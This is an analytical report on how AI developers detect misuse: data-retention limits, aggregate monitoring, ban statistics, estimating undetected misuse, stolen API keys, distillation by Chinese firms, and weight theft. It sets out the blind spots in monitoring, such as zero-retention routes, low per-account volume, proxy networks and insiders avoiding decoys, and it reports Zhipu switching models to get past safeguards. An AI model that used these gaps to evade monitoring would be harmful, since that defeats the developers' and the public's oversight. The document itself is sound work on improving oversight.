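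### The privacy objection

Developers could reduce several of these blind spots by keeping more text and letting more staff read it. Many customers object because the text contains other people's secrets. When Fable 5 required data sharing on Bedrock, hospitals that had a health-data contract with AWS risked needing a second one with Anthropic. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

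Stored text can also leak or end up in a lawsuit. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their data.

One reply is to restrict who can read the text. By default, Anthropic employees can't read the conversations that the company keeps under its 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

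Both companies have also designed systems in which the customer can hold the logs while software searches them for patterns. OpenAI's is Private Safety Processing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which sends its warnings to the customer's own staff. These warnings are useful when someone has stolen the customer's key, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. They would be much less useful against the biology platform, because its operators would have received the warnings about their own activity.

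Critics reply that the AI company's software must still read the text, even if its employees can't. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* also notes that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper, but this is the company's own description and doesn't replace an independent audit.

### Looking for patterns without reading conversations

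Developers can also study usage in aggregate. Anthropic introduced a system called Clio for this in 2024. A model summarises each conversation without the private details, and software groups similar summaries. Staff then see a description of each group that is large enough. Google does something simpler for a version of Gemini 4 with looser cyber restrictions. It creates "anonymized shingles", short overlapping fragments that software can compare to find near-identical text.

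This kind of analysis is best at finding large, repetitive operations. In two weeks of April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, in conversations with at least 25,000 users. Nothing in any single exchange distinguished it from ordinary role-play. Aggregate analysis could have given good reason to investigate by showing that many accounts were sending very similar instructions, but it could not have shown that the apps advertised their service as fully human.

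Aggregate monitoring is much worse at finding one dangerous person. Suppose staff see only groups of at least 100 conversations. Someone who holds three conversations about a nerve agent will disappear into a larger group, such as "chemistry questions", or won't appear at all. Lowering the minimum would make that person easier to find, but would also expose the only patient asking about a rare disease. Even aggregated data can carry some privacy risk, and Sidhu and colleagues point to research on attacks that re-identify people.

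Aggregate analysis also can't recover text that the developer never had or has already deleted. The table shows what is available to the developer through each route, leaving aside the problem of intent.

| Route | What the developer can see live | What it can see later | What it never sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat app | All text | Saved chats, and flagged chats for longer | Activity elsewhere |
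| Ordinary API account | All text | Text within the retention period | Activity elsewhere, and often who the end user is |
| Zero data retention | All text, through automated checks | Account records; at Anthropic, also scores and flagged text | Past text that nobody flagged |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | All text, through automated checks | Type and severity of alerts | Stored text, unless the customer shares it |
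| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | No text | No text | All text, though AWS keeps some |
| Several developers' models | Its own part | Its own part, if kept | The other developers' parts |
| Open weights on a private machine | Nothing | Nothing | All use |

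## Does anyone know how often models are jailbroken and misused?

Developers publish much more about the misuse they catch than about how common misuse is. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI describe individual operations in detail, and Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans. To turn such figures into a rate, a developer would need to know the total amount of use and the number of harmful uses, including those nobody noticed.

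### What the misuse reports contain

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, from cyberattacks to illicit distillation (covertly collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model). Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists six cases of people writing software for conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. These cases don't establish China's share of all such misuse, because Anthropic's investigators may have had better leads there.

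OpenAI's latest misuse report, from October 8, 2026, describes two influence operations. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and that Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China, but doesn't give the number of accounts in each. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers another cluster.

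These three reports mostly describe foreign propaganda, but they aren't a representative sample of ChatGPT misuse. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for suspected child sexual abuse, according to its *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI introduces its June report by saying its mission includes stopping authoritarian governments from using AI to interfere in democracies. Its choice of cases therefore partly reflects what it wants to draw attention to.

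Google's cases come from a wider range of sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. The May edition drew on Gemini, Google's own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for victims. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that Google disabled accounts tied to several campaigns, but gives no number.

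The people in these reports may also be unusually careless. One of the Chinese groups in OpenAI's June report had ChatGPT edit internal work reports that described the group's aims and how it avoided detection on Facebook. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's report left a server's address and login details for other tools exposed. More careful operators would give investigators less to find, so they are probably underrepresented in these reports.

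The reports are much better evidence of what people can do with a model than of how often they do it, and for some harms, what people can do matters more. The Next Web describes a single Claude subscriber in Mali who built a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards, a case that would add only one to a count of misused accounts.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. From the accounts that the company investigated and banned, they chose only those with enough detail to match the user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

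They summarised what each user had done and extracted 13,873 observations of malicious activity from the summaries. The observations covered 482 techniques, and the median account used 16. About two-thirds of the users (560) got help writing malware. Only 54 used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

The researchers also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

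Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. A hypothetical example shows how much detection would have to improve to explain all of it. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use a model in each half of the year. In the first half, the developer catches 400 of the low-risk attackers and 200 of the higher-risk ones, so a third of those caught are higher-risk. In the second half, it again catches 400 low-risk attackers but 510 higher-risk ones, so the higher-risk share rises to 56% even though the mix of attackers hasn't changed.

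Better detection could explain a good part of the rise, but probably not all of it. For it to explain the whole rise, the developer would have had to become about two and a half times as good at catching higher-risk attackers, without getting any better at catching the rest. That is a lot to achieve in six months.

Guru and colleagues report that users increasingly wanted help with tasks inside networks they had already entered, such as listing accounts. This is consistent with a real change in behaviour, but the data come from the same selected accounts, so better detection could also have affected the result. They also conclude that more people are using AI for cyber operations. Their main evidence is the rise in the higher-risk share, which would also increase if low-risk attackers left.

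The selection rule probably affects other results. For example, 80% of the users misused Claude Code, but the rule may well favour users of coding agents, because an agent that has run hundreds of commands leaves much more to catalogue than a chat in which Claude refused the first request. The 80% therefore doesn't measure Claude Code's share of all cyber misuse.

Anthropic has since updated its classifiers and probes to look for the behaviour of the highest-risk users. This is a sensible use of the study, but it will make any follow-up harder to interpret. The measured share of higher-risk accounts could rise again just because Anthropic is now looking for them.

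### Counts of bans and reports

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Its earlier totals were much lower:

| Period | Accounts banned | Where Anthropic published the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | *Platform Security* (2025) |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) |
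| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | *System Trust and Reporting* (January 2026) |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | *System Trust and Reporting* (July 2026) |

Anthropic's count of banned accounts fell by 37% in early 2025 and rose nearly eightfold a year later, but these changes don't show how much misuse changed. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by cause, and they can include breaches of its terms of service and use from unsupported countries. The total could have risen because Anthropic gained users, improved its detection or enforced its country rules more strictly. Banned people also come back, and one person who opens fifty new accounts can add fifty bans.

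Some of the bans were mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, about one for every 29 bans, and overturned 42,000 bans. If everyone who was wrongly banned appealed and won, there were about 42,000 mistakes. If Anthropic was wrong as often about the people who didn't appeal, there were about 1.2 million. The true number is probably closer to the lower figure, because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, but this can't be confirmed from the published numbers.

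Child-safety reports are more specific than bans, but they also depend on how abuse is detected. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from matching uploads against a database of known abuse images. Matching can't find an image that nobody has identified before. OpenAI made more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic, which could reflect more users or more image uploads rather than a higher rate of abuse.

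The EU's Digital Services Act also requires both companies to publish counts of their content moderation actions. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts two actions when it removes a piece of content and closes the account, and that it groups warnings with suspensions. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025. Neither set of figures was designed to measure how often people misuse a model.

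| Publication | What the company counts | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, transparency page | Bans, appeals, overturned bans, child-safety reports | Causes of bans, number of users, successful jailbreaks |
| Guru and colleagues | 832 accounts by technique and risk | Total cyber bans, attempts, missed cases |
| OpenAI, transparency page | Child-safety reports, government data requests | Total bans, successful jailbreaks |
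| OpenAI, EU report | Moderation actions by type of violation | Use outside the EU |
| OpenAI, June misuse report | Two clusters | Number of accounts, total use, missed cases |

Companies may count the same kind of event in different units. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one distillation campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). That campaign would add more than 15,000 to a total of banned accounts but only one to a list of operations. Google described some of the campaigns against its own models by the number of prompts, which exceeded 100 million.

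Successful jailbreaks would be particularly hard to count. Suppose people try to jailbreak a model 10,000 times in a week and succeed 100 times, and a monitor flags 80 of the harmful answers. The developer can count those 80, but the other 20 look like ordinary conversations in the log. If a better monitor flags 95 out of 100 the following week, the number of known jailbreaks will rise even though the model is no easier to jailbreak.

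A developer therefore can't find out how much it misses by counting its catches more carefully. It needs some independent way to check them.

### Planted tests

One way is to have testers misuse the model on purpose, without telling the investigators which accounts are tests. Suppose the testers run 100 accounts and the investigators catch 60. If the investigators also catch 300 real cases in the same period, and these are 60% of the total, there were about 500:

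300 / 0.60 = 500

They would have missed about 200. With only 100 tests, chance alone leaves a range of about 430 to 600.

The calculation assumes that the tests are as easy to catch as real misuse. If real attackers hide better than the testers, the estimate will be too low. If investigators catch only 30% of real cases, for example, the true total is 1,000. The estimate will be too high if the tests are harder to catch than real misuse. Investigators might catch 60% of expert testers but 90% of ordinary criminals, in which case there were only about 333 real cases.

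In practice, an estimate seems more likely to be too low, because testers tend to imitate the kinds of misuse the company already knows about.

The estimate also depends on the mix of tests. Suppose 80 of the 100 test accounts commit fraud, and the investigators catch 56 of them. The other 20 attempt hacking, and the investigators catch 4. The overall detection rate is still 60%. But if the 300 real catches were 240 frauds and 60 hacking cases, the separate detection rates of 70% and 20% imply about 640 cases in total, not 500. A developer should therefore calculate the rate separately for each kind of misuse, which takes many more tests.

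Tips also complicate the estimate, because a planted fraud account has no real victims and so no bank will call the developer about it. If the developer found 60 of the 300 real cases only because outsiders complained, it should leave those 60 out. The estimate is then 240 / 0.60, or 400.

Jailbreak tests such as FAR.AI's can't measure this detection rate. To measure it, a planted test has to continue after the model answers, long enough to give the investigators a fair chance of finding the account.

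### Overlap between two sources

A developer with two separate sources of misuse cases can estimate the total number of cases using capture-recapture. Ecologists sometimes use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose its own investigators find 200 operations, outsiders such as banks and journalists report 50, and 20 operations are on both lists. The investigators found 20 of the outsiders' 50, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all operations, the total is:

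200 × 50 / 20 = 500

The two lists contain 230 different operations out of an estimated total of about 500, so about 270 remain undiscovered. Because only 20 operations appear on both lists, the estimated total has a wide range, from about 370 to 720.

This method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an operation on the outsiders' list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the investigators' list. That often won't be true, because a large, clumsy operation is easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are another 300 quiet operations that neither source can detect. They don't change any of the three numbers in the calculation, so the estimate is still 500 even though the true total is 800.

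The estimate can also be far too high. If the investigators mostly look for hacking and the outsiders mostly report propaganda, the lists might have only five operations in common, and the estimate would then be 2,000.

Careless record-keeping can also make the estimate too low. If a developer learns of an operation from a tip, as Anthropic did with the radio propaganda network, and also counts it as its own discovery, the overlap looks larger than it is. Ten such mistakes in the example would change the calculation to 210 × 50 / 30 and lower the estimate to 350.

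It can be hard to tell whether two reports describe the same operation. OpenAI's June report describes a network of fake accounts on X that amplified posts from a banned ChatGPT operation, though none of the accounts appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT themselves. If an outsider reported these accounts, OpenAI might not connect the report to the operation it had banned. Missed matches reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

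Google is well placed to try this method because it owns Mandiant. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign, traced by Mandiant, in which an attacker used an AI coding chatbot to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. Whenever Mandiant finds that an attacker used Gemini, Google could check whether its own monitors had already flagged the account. But Mandiant usually starts investigating after a victim has noticed something, so its cases probably overrepresent attacks that are easy to notice, and the resulting estimate would be too low.

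### Random review

A developer could also have people read a random sample of sessions. The developer wouldn't have to guess how well attackers hide from the monitor, because the sample doesn't depend on the monitor. But when misuse is rare, people would have to read a huge number of sessions.

If a share r of all sessions is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n sessions contains no harmful ones is:

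(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

Suppose the developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate, r, is below 1 in 100,000. It needs a sample large enough that, if the rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding no cases would be at most 5%. The chance falls to 5% when r times the sample size, n, is about 3, so n has to be about 300,000.

The reviewers also have to find no harmful sessions among the 300,000. If they find one, they need a sample of about 470,000 to support the same limit. Even if the true rate is only 1 in a million, a sample of 300,000 has about a one in four chance of including at least one harmful session.

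At ten minutes per session, the review would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 working years. A language model could do most of the reading, but the result would then depend on how much that model misses.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful session they read. If they recognise half of them, finding nothing in 300,000 sessions shows only that the rate is below 2 in 100,000, so the developer's stated limit is too low. Spreading a harmful project over several sessions has a similar effect.

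Reviewers who are too suspicious cause the opposite error. If they wrongly judge 1 in 10,000 harmless sessions to be harmful, they will report about 30 false cases in a sample of 300,000. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the same sample would contain only about three real cases. The developer would count about 33 cases and overestimate misuse roughly elevenfold.

The sample must also represent all use. A developer can't draw stored sessions from customers with zero data retention, or from Bedrock if only AWS has the text. If attackers prefer those routes, an estimate from the remaining traffic will understate misuse of the model as a whole. Random review also requires people to read private conversations without reason for suspicion, whereas Anthropic normally restricts its reviewers to cases such as automated flags.

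Developers can review fewer sessions by sampling suspicious ones more heavily. Suppose a monitor ranks 10 million sessions, and reviewers sample 10,000 of the 100,000 with the highest scores. If they find five harmful sessions, there are probably about 50 in that group. But if they also sample 10,000 of the other 9.9 million and find nothing, that larger group could still contain nearly 3,000 harmful sessions. Ranking helps a lot if the monitor gives harmful sessions fairly high scores, but it hardly helps reviewers find attacks that get very low scores.

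Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable and Mythos. Readers can't use this finding to set an upper limit on the rate of such activity, because they don't know how many sessions reviewers examined or how the reviewers chose them.

### Whether developers publish such estimates

Anthropic's transparency page and its study of the 832 accounts contain no estimate of how much misuse the company missed. OpenAI's transparency page and June misuse report don't contain one either. Either company may have made an estimate privately, but outsiders can't calculate one from the figures in these documents.

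Reflection AI has published something close. Its probe caught 72.7% of harmful deployment sessions at the stricter alert limit. But a language model classified which sessions were harmful, so an attack that both the model and the probe overlooked wouldn't count as a miss.

An overlap figure would take less work to produce than a large random review. Anthropic already receives leads from outside partners, so it could publish the percentage of partner-reported operations that its own systems had already flagged. Readers would also need the number of reports, because catching 4 out of 5 is much weaker evidence than catching 80 out of 100.

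Companies have a reasonable security objection to publishing detailed figures. If a developer announced that it caught 90% of fraud but only 20% of a particular kind of hacking, it would show attackers where to concentrate. It could avoid much of this risk by publishing figures for broad categories after a delay, or by giving the detailed figures only to a regulator.

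## Can developers detect stolen accounts and large-scale copying of a model's answers?

Some misuse involves requests that look harmless individually and seem to come from ordinary customers. A thief with a stolen API key uses a real customer's identity, while a company copying a model's answers in bulk may use thousands of false identities. In both cases, the developer can have the full text of every request without knowing who sent it.

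### Stolen API keys

Anthropic lists three things that a criminal gains from a stolen key: something to resell, computing power that somebody else pays for, and cover.

A thief's requests are harder to spot when the key's owner already sends many. A sudden jump in requests would stand out at the bookkeeping firm. But if the key belongs to a software company that sends 200,000 requests a day, a thief who sends 1,000 adds only 0.5%, which is probably less than the normal daily variation.

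The thief's location sometimes helps reveal the theft. But criminals often find keys that programmers have left inside phone apps, and one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for secrets. If an app uses such a key to contact the model directly, its legitimate requests already come from phones all over the world, so a request from an unfamiliar address is only weak evidence of theft.

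Classifiers and probes work on the text regardless of who owns the key, so a request to break into a server should look odd if it's sent with a bookkeeper's stolen key, but much less odd with a security company's. The developer also has to be fairly sure a key is stolen before disabling it, because that cuts off the real customer too.

The affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and kept attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. They had stolen a victim's AI keys from the victim's software suppliers, so the owner of such a key may find no trace of a break-in on its own systems.

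In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The targets included European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacktivist searched publicly available software packages for keys, tested them and switched between the working ones, so the traffic blended in with the owners'. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list.

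The thieves took all these keys from customers' systems, so Anthropic could detect only their use, not their theft. Anthropic doesn't say what exposed either campaign or whether a monitor had flagged the traffic earlier. The attackers used the keys for three weeks in one campaign and a month in the other, but Anthropic may have noticed sooner and spent the rest of the time investigating.

### Resellers and proxy networks

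Many stolen keys end up with brokers, who sell them to unauthorised resellers of AI access. The resellers use each key until its allowance runs out, then switch to another. Resetting a stolen login doesn't always lock the thief out, because malware still on the owner's computer can send them the new one.

One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic couldn't see the requests that went to the other model, though it could see any later use of the stolen logins.

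Larger resellers run proxy networks, which pass many people's requests through accounts the network controls. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so these networks attract ordinary users as well as AI companies. The operators open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and also use stolen keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed AI companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. These networks also use cloud platforms, some of which, such as Amazon Bedrock, don't show Anthropic the text.

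### The campaigns that Anthropic has attributed

Distillation can be legitimate. Developers routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the answers of their own larger ones. Anthropic objects to competitors who covertly train their models on Claude's answers without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's September report gives much larger numbers. The daily averages below are each total divided by the number of days it covers.

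| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day operation |
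| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Over 1,500 |

Alibaba ran the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has measured. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train its Qwen models and used Claude to help build its systems for developing AI. Zhipu had Claude judge other models' answers and clean up training data.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then sent their saved conversations to Claude to produce training data.

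Forwarded requests can mislead an investigator about who is using the model. Among the requests that DeepSeek forwarded to Claude, Anthropic found some from a person handling data for a Russian government agency linked to the defence ministry. The text pointed to Russia, but DeepSeek was sending the requests, and the person thought they were using DeepSeek.

Some copying may produce no unusual traffic. SenseTime's training data included Claude conversations bought from data vendors, which got them from intermediaries that logged their users' chats. Those users were using Claude for their own purposes, so although Anthropic might have spotted an unauthorised intermediary, nothing in the requests would have shown that someone would sell the answers. Anthropic also says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, probably to collect conversations in the same way.

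### What the Alibaba figures imply

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. This is a lot for someone chatting, but a busy programmer might reach several hundred a day because a coding agent can send a request for every step it takes.

An earlier count gives a much lower figure. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, or about 26 per account per day over the 45 days. Many accounts may have been open for only part of that period, so their daily average while open was probably higher.

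Moonshot's forwarding operation was even harder to spot by volume because it averaged fewer than six requests per account per day. A limit of 1,000 requests a day would have missed the average account in both campaigns, while a limit low enough to catch Moonshot's accounts would have flagged a huge number of ordinary users. The total volume looks alarming only after someone has linked the accounts.

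Anthropic's two counts of Alibaba's exchanges also differ a lot. If the June letter included all of Alibaba's traffic up to June 5, the rest of the 151 million exchanges must have arrived in the following eight weeks, at about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the average in the letter. If the traffic was instead steady at 1.6 million a day from the start of May, Alibaba would have sent about 59 million exchanges by June 5, and Anthropic would have attributed more than half of them to Alibaba only after writing the letter.

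The September report doesn't show how many of the exchanges Anthropic recognised at the time and how many it found later by searching its records. It gives the number of exchanges "observed", but not when Anthropic first flagged the traffic, when it linked the accounts or when it identified Alibaba.

The figures show that identifying Alibaba wasn't enough to stop it. Anthropic's letter telling US senators about the campaign was dated June 10. Even at the peak rate of 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba could have sent at most 123 million between May 1 and that date. If both figures count the same traffic, at least 28 million exchanges came after the letter.

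The MiniMax case from February is clearer. Anthropic says it detected that campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### How investigators connect the accounts

The most direct evidence comes from account metadata, which is information about an account or request other than its text. It includes IP addresses (which identify an internet connection), payment details and sign-up information. In the February cases, Anthropic matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Alibaba made its accounts harder to trace by using throwaway email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that make traffic seem to come from people's homes.

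Accounts can also share infrastructure or show coordinated activity. DeepSeek's accounts used the same payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Unrelated customers would be unlikely to do all three. But accounts on the same network may serve different companies. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who attributed all the network's requests to one company would overcount that company's requests.

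Repeated prompts are another clue. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. A legitimate business with 50,000 spreadsheets could send that prompt 50,000 times. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow skill. This clue is weaker when a company forwards its real customers' requests, because those are as varied as anyone else's.

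In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. It recommends some simpler checks, including looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with far more use than expected for their price. These checks would probably catch careless operators, but an operator with enough accounts can keep each one's use below the limit.

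Location checks can annoy both the people they are meant to catch and others. Hale (2026) reports in *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* that Claude Code was tracking whether people used it from China. Alibaba then banned its employees from using the tool.

Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a proxy network instead of banning its accounts one at a time. Banning one account warns the operator, who can change whatever gave the account away while thousands of others keep working. An investigator who waits can map more of the network and remove it all at once.

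But at Alibaba's average rate, ten more days of investigation would let it collect another 16 million exchanges. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Once a company has enough data, banning all of its accounts may do little to stop it from training its model.

### What happened after the bans

When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. The February report says that proxy networks generally replace banned accounts with new ones. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that some operators automatically switch routes when a developer blocks one.

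All three companies that Anthropic accused in February appear again in September. DeepSeek's count rose about 80-fold, from 150,000 exchanges to 12.1 million, and the new count covers only two weeks. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but if Anthropic's attribution is right, public exposure didn't persuade DeepSeek to stop.

Zhipu first tried to collect answers about hacking from Claude Fable, but its safeguards got in the way. Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

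Anthropic now relies partly on measures that don't require it to find every offending account. It can demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans users who fail the check. Claude also gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful for training other models.

The US agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. This could spoil the copiers' training data without alerting them that the developer has found their account. But if the developer is wrong about an account, a paying customer gets worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures, so this one may not work for long.

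### The replies from China and the state of the evidence

Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters in June, and it hadn't responded to the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* either, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called Anthropic's accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" from Chinese competitors. Anthropic accused SenseTime too three months later.

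China's government has responded more directly, with its Ministry of Commerce rejecting a US accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3 (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, 2026, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). In September the ministry called the US agencies' allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

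Anthropic doesn't dispute that the technique is common, but that doesn't settle whether these companies ran the fake accounts.

A better objection is that outsiders can't check the attributions. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the claims against Moonshot. Anthropic has since published much more detail, but not the metadata that ties the accounts to each company. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and used its February findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

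The US agencies name six companies, five of which Anthropic also accuses. This gives Anthropic's accusations some support, although the agencies may have relied on information from the American developers. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet they list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the copied models. They also state that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and the attempts on Fable that it describes were by Zhipu.

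Chinese companies probably did copy Claude's answers on a large scale. Anthropic's cases include details that would be hard to explain otherwise, such as MiniMax's sudden change of target and metadata that matched named employees. The exact totals are less certain because they depend on how Anthropic attributed traffic from shared networks.

### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

OpenAI warned US lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was targeting it and other leading American AI companies, according to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026). Lawfare reports that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini that month.

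These disclosures, along with the larger campaigns that OpenAI and Google reported, suggest that Anthropic's experience isn't unusual. The campaigns are hard to compare, though, because OpenAI counted accounts and Google counted prompts.

Each developer may also see only part of a campaign. Zhipu collected answers about hacking from another American company's model and had Claude grade them, so Anthropic saw the grading requests and the other company saw the requests that produced the answers. For this reason, the US agencies recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, and in some of the February cases its partners had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

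## Would a developer notice the theft of a model's weights?

A company that copies Claude by training a model on its answers has to keep sending requests, which Anthropic can study. A thief who copies the weights never needs to contact Anthropic again, so Anthropic has to notice the theft itself or come across traces of the stolen model later.

A developer would probably notice a clumsy outsider copying several terabytes. It is much less likely to notice theft by an intelligence agency or by an employee who works with the weights every day. Anthropic excludes both from its main security claim.

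### What the copying looks like

A model's weights are files that each server has to load before it can answer requests. If a developer runs 2,000 servers and each loads the model once a day, the access log records 2,000 reads a day. A thief who reads the files once adds only one more, so counting reads won't help much in detecting the theft.

Who reads the files, and from where, matters more. Software can easily flag an engineer's laptop opening them, because laptops don't serve customers. But if an intruder has taken over one of the 2,000 servers that do, the read looks normal, and only the data leaving that server afterwards would reveal the theft.

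Anthropic's public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 plan for detecting the theft of model weights. The company planned to collect its security logs in one place, run automated checks on access to weights and have staff review that access by hand. It also planned to plant fake weights as decoys. Nobody has a good reason to open a decoy, so an alert from one is rarely a false alarm. But an employee who knows where the real weights are could steal them without touching a decoy.

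Anthropic planned a programme to catch insiders by encouraging staff to report suspicious behaviour. The company also requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights, according to its *Risk Report* (February 2026). A dishonest employee therefore needs an accomplice or a believable excuse, and the request leaves a record.

Controls that block a thief can also alert the developer. Anthropic's systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the login details are valid. A rejected request from a real employee's account is a good reason to call that employee, because someone else may be using the account.

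All of this depends on complete records, which Anthropic doesn't seem to have yet. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for threats.

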